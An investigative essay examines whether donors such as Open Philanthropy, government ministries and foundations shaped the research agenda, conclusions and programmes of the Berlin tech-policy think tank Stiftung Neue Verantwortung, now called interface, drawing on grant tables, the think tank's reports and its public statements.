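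Other grants in the same programme fit this explanation. Open Philanthropy gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $13.3 million over four years to model trends in AI, and paid the forecasting company Hypermind $121,124 to help run a tournament on AI development, with questions on hardware and supercomputing. SNV's grant was about a thirtieth the size of MIT's. SNV could accept the grant without sharing the funder's worries, since the same data on chips would help anyone who wanted Europe's industry to compete.

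Stiftung Neue Verantwortung recorded €76,230 from Open Philanthropy as income in 2022, which was about a fifth of the grant and 3.8% of the organisation's income that year. For 2024, interface lists €219,000 from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, for its data science unit, chip programme and core costs, and labels the money unrestricted. The amount is doubtful, as are others on that list.

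There seems to be no public record of a second grant, and the €219,000 could have come from the 2022 grant. If that amount is for 2023, as several others on the list probably are, about €95,000 of the grant would have been left for 2024. That is small enough to explain why interface did not name Coefficient Giving in the Lobbyregister for that year. But the 2022 grant was for reports on two subjects, so it does not fit the label of unrestricted funding as well. Perhaps the funder loosened its terms, interface used the wrong label, or there was a second, less restricted grant that neither announced.

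### Which reports the grant paid for

The chip study by Hess and colleagues is the most obvious candidate. SNV published it 13 months after the award. The chip experts and data scientists who wrote it collected data on 1,418 funding rounds for 1,144 chip startups and worked out which countries the investors and startups came from. However, in the acknowledgements they thank only Stiftung Mercator for supporting the two programmes behind the study.

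*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) also credits only Mercator. The report covers the risks of AI models that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Its note on the authors mentions Pegah Maham's earlier study of AI talent flows in Germany, which matches the other half of the grant's purpose, but does not name that study's funder. These acknowledgements therefore don't show which reports Open Philanthropy funded.

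SNV named Open Philanthropy in its table for 2022, so it was probably not hiding the grant. The chip study also leaves out the Dutch economics ministry and the German Foreign Office, which both funded SNV's chip research that year. The thanks to Mercator may have been standard wording. Still, someone who read only the study would not learn that two governments and a funder concerned with AI risk had paid for work in the same programme.

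### Three kinds of influence

A funder can affect what researchers conclude, which topics they study, and which programmes survive. Each would leave different evidence.

The best evidence that a donor influenced SNV's conclusions would be a draft that changed after the donor saw it, or an account from a researcher who had come under pressure. Without such evidence, one could compare SNV's findings with those of similar researchers who had no money from the same donor. A conclusion that suits the donor is weak evidence by itself, because donors often choose researchers who already agree with them.

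A donor's influence on research topics would show up in grant applications. If researchers planned one study and rewrote the proposal to suit a foundation, the foundation changed their agenda, even if it never commented on the results. Outsiders can only check whether a think tank takes up new subjects when a donor arrives. This is weaker evidence, because the donor and the think tank may both be reacting to the news.

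Showing that a funder determined which programmes survived would require evidence that staff wanted to continue working on a subject but had to stop when the money ended. This could happen without the donor intending it, for example if the donor changed its strategy for reasons unrelated to the think tank.

### The case that funders shaped the agenda

No critic appears to have publicly accused SNV or interface of letting donors set its agenda, and no former employee seems to have described pressure from a funder. The argument about project money in the Quincy Institute's discussion was about think tanks in general. But one can make a fairly strong case for donor influence from SNV's own figures and statements.

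About 72% of SNV's income in 2022 was given for a stated subject or project. SNV wrote that it asks foundations and public bodies for "the resources needed to investigate a specific topic". Staff may well think of the topic first, as SNV said they did, but they also know what Hewlett or Open Society Foundations usually funds. A researcher with three good ideas therefore has a reason to develop the one a donor is likely to support. Over several years, this can shape a whole programme without anyone giving an instruction.

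Donors also choose which organisations to approach. The European AI & Society Fund reported that some foundations accept applications only by invitation, and that it had begun pointing its partner foundations to groups whose work might match their priorities. A group whose work doesn't match those priorities may never get the chance to apply.

Some grants came with a policy goal as well as a subject. According to the Lobbyregister entry for 2022, the Foreign Office wanted its chip grant to help make Europe's chip industry more competitive. The Dutch grant had a similar aim. SNV could still recommend whatever it liked, but the premise of the Foreign Office project was that Europe should try to compete, so whether to spend the money on something else was outside its scope.

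A more recent example is South Korea. interface lists €46,000 from the Korea Foundation for 2024, restricted to its chip programme. Seeling (2026), writing in the think tank's summer newsletter, *2026 Nr. 2*, reports that interface's chip researchers held a workshop in Seoul that year. interface's *Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe* records that they followed it in October with a case study of commercial cooperation between South Korea and the EU. Korea is one of the world's main chip producers, so interface had good reasons to study it even without the grant, and the Korea Foundation may not have paid for the 2026 work. But the grant could help explain why the case study was about Korea rather than Japan or Taiwan.

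All of this is compatible with SNV's older rule that donors may not "determine" its topics. interface now says that funders have "no influence" over topics, which is much harder to defend.

### What was already under way

The case is much weaker against Open Philanthropy in particular, because SNV was working on both AI and chips before the grant:

| Year | AI | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Foreign Office and Mercator fund work on AI and foreign policy; Luminate funds work on a European approach to AI | No funding listed |
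| 2020 | Mercator funds an AI analysis unit and, with the Foreign Office, work on international AI governance | Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Finland fund research; SNV publishes an introduction to the supply chain in October |
| 2021 | The Foreign Office funds AI work | The Foreign Office funds chip work; SNV publishes a data study of chip research in June |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy makes its grant in March; Mercator funds the data science unit | Open Philanthropy and Mercator join the Foreign Office and the Dutch ministry as funders |
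| 2023 | SNV publishes its report on general-purpose AI in July | SNV publishes its chip startup study in April |

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung was working on AI at least three years before the Open Philanthropy grant. In 2019 it received €94,162 from the Foreign Office for AI and foreign policy alone, more than it booked from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

If a donor led SNV to study chips, it was more likely one of the governments than Open Philanthropy. Four governments were paying by 2020, and SNV had never worked with the Swedish, Dutch or Finnish ministries before. The tables do not show whether SNV proposed the research or a ministry asked for it.

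SNV may also have chosen to study chips without a donor's influence. Kleinhans (2023) writes in *Chip Diplomacy* that the shortages of the early 2020s made governments reconsider their dependence on foreign chips. A think tank that advises governments on technology would probably have noticed this too, though SNV still needed funding to hire people to study it.

### Did Open Philanthropy's money change the work?

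The grant could still have expanded existing work or changed its direction. It was large enough to matter, since spread over three years it would have come to about €130,000 a year, more than the Dutch ministry paid in 2022.

The rate at which SNV published chip papers rose only slightly, though. The study by Hess and colleagues lists six from the 17 months before the grant. In the 14 months from March 2022, SNV published six more, including the startup study itself. At least two of the later six probably had other funders. One was the first report of the China Semiconductor Observatory, for which the consultancy GOPA paid a fee. The other belonged to a series on Europe and China whose title closely resembles the name of a Foreign Office project.

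SNV had also used the method before. Its data study of June 2021, *Who is developing the chips of the future?*, combined chip expertise with data analysis, and three of its four authors also worked on the startup study. Open Philanthropy may have chosen SNV because of that earlier study, in which case it was paying for more of what SNV already did.

The report on general-purpose AI is the best evidence of a change in direction. SNV's AI projects in the 2019 and 2020 tables were mostly about foreign policy and international governance. In the report, Maham and Küspert warn that AI models could behave in ways their developers did not intend, which raises concerns about "catastrophic or even existential risks", and that they could make biological weapons easier to produce. Open Philanthropy had programmes on both subjects. The report came out 16 months after the grant, and Maham led the AI and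 data science programme.

There are good reasons to doubt that the grant caused this. In June 2023, a month before the report came out, the European Parliament proposed direct rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and negotiators still had to settle the final text. A technology think tank could see that the topic mattered without a donor's help. The report also covers nine kinds of risk, and most of them, such as discrimination, privacy violations and the concentration of economic power, are not concerns specific to a funder worried about catastrophes. Maham and Küspert took advice from SNV colleagues who worked on cybersecurity, disinformation, platforms and surveillance, which may explain why the list is so broad.

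Maham's own interests are another possible explanation. DLD's *Pegah Maham*, a conference profile, describes her as interested in measuring and forecasting AI progress, its risks and how to govern it. Someone with those interests could have written the report with Mercator's money alone. But the two explanations overlap, since a funder can support a think tank because it likes what a particular researcher wants to do. Open Philanthropy may also have freed some of Mercator's money for the risk report if it paid for data work that Mercator would otherwise have covered.

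Later work suggests that any shift was limited. interface continued to study the most capable models, and its *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications* page includes a paper on why the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI should require third-party assessments. By late 2026, however, interface's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed two subjects: Europe's supply of AI talent, and AI systems, markets and governance. The second still includes safety, but the newest papers on the page are about startups, publicly funded computing power and AI skills at work. In another 2026 paper, Nicole Lemke argued that Europe's best opportunities lie outside the race to build the most advanced models.

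Open Philanthropy's money probably helped SNV do more of its existing data work, and may have made it somewhat easier for SNV to work on the risks of advanced AI. There is little sign that the money gave SNV a new agenda.

### Programmes that ended or found new donors

The funding tables suggest more strongly that money affects which subjects last. In 2019, three donors gave Stiftung Neue Verantwortung a total of €75,000 for work on the digital energy transition. In 2020, none of the three gave money, and no other donor funded that subject. Luminate had supported research on the data economy since at least 2019. Funding for that research disappeared from the tables after 2021, although Luminate continued to give core funding.

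SNV may have finished these projects as planned, or the researchers may have left. But because most of its grants were short, it regularly had to find new money for a subject or drop it. Luminate's core funding could in principle have paid for more work on the data economy. If SNV chose to spend it on something else, ending that work was at least partly its own decision.

Interface's research on AI talent has continued beyond its first funder's support. Open Philanthropy paid for work on the subject in 2022, and by 2024 Carl Zeiss Stiftung was funding interface's research on AI workers. In 2026 interface published new studies of AI talent worldwide and in Germany. The emphasis may have changed with the donor. Open Philanthropy was interested in the risks of advanced AI, while interface now asks how Europe can attract and keep AI professionals. But SNV had already studied AI talent flows in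 Germany, so this could also be the same interest in a new form.

Staff turnover makes these changes harder to interpret. Maham, Küspert and Jan-Peter Kleinhans, who wrote many of the chip papers, have all left. When a senior researcher leaves, work on a subject can decline even if a donor would still have paid for it.

### Criticism of governments that pay

The most useful public evidence on whether donors shape interface's conclusions is what it says about governments that fund it. In the Lobbyregister, interface describes Germany's law implementing the NIS-2 directive as a missed chance for consistent regulation. It says Germany now has fragmented rules as well as fragmented cybersecurity institutions and strategy. interface sent members of parliament a 21-page statement on the law in October 2025. In March 2026, it responded to a draft law on active cyber defence, asking the government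 to evaluate the measurable security gains from each measure and limit the measures to what is necessary.

interface was therefore willing to criticise the federal government in public while taking its money. The Foreign Office's funding even rose in 2025, although it may have agreed the grants before interface sent its statement. But the Interior Ministry was responsible for both laws, and it is not one of the federal bodies that interface names as grant-givers for 2024. A harsh paper on the Foreign Office's own cyber diplomacy would be better evidence.

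interface also wants tighter limits on how German intelligence services analyse data automatically, with binding powers for the data protection commissioner. This again shows independence from the government. It says little about independence from Open Society Foundations, which has funded SNV's work on intelligence oversight for years and probably welcomes such proposals.

A paper Kleinhans published in April 2021 provides a better test. In it, he called a factory in Europe for the most advanced chips "a bad investment". The Foreign Office was funding SNV's chip research that year and wanted advice on strengthening Europe's chip industry. Its money evidently did not stop SNV from rejecting one of the most ambitious ways to do that. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that government funders simply bought support for chip subsidies, though it does not rule out pressure on other papers.

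Testing Open Philanthropy's influence in the same way requires knowing which reports it paid for. SNV did publish the data behind the startup study, so anyone who suspects the results were slanted can check the figures.
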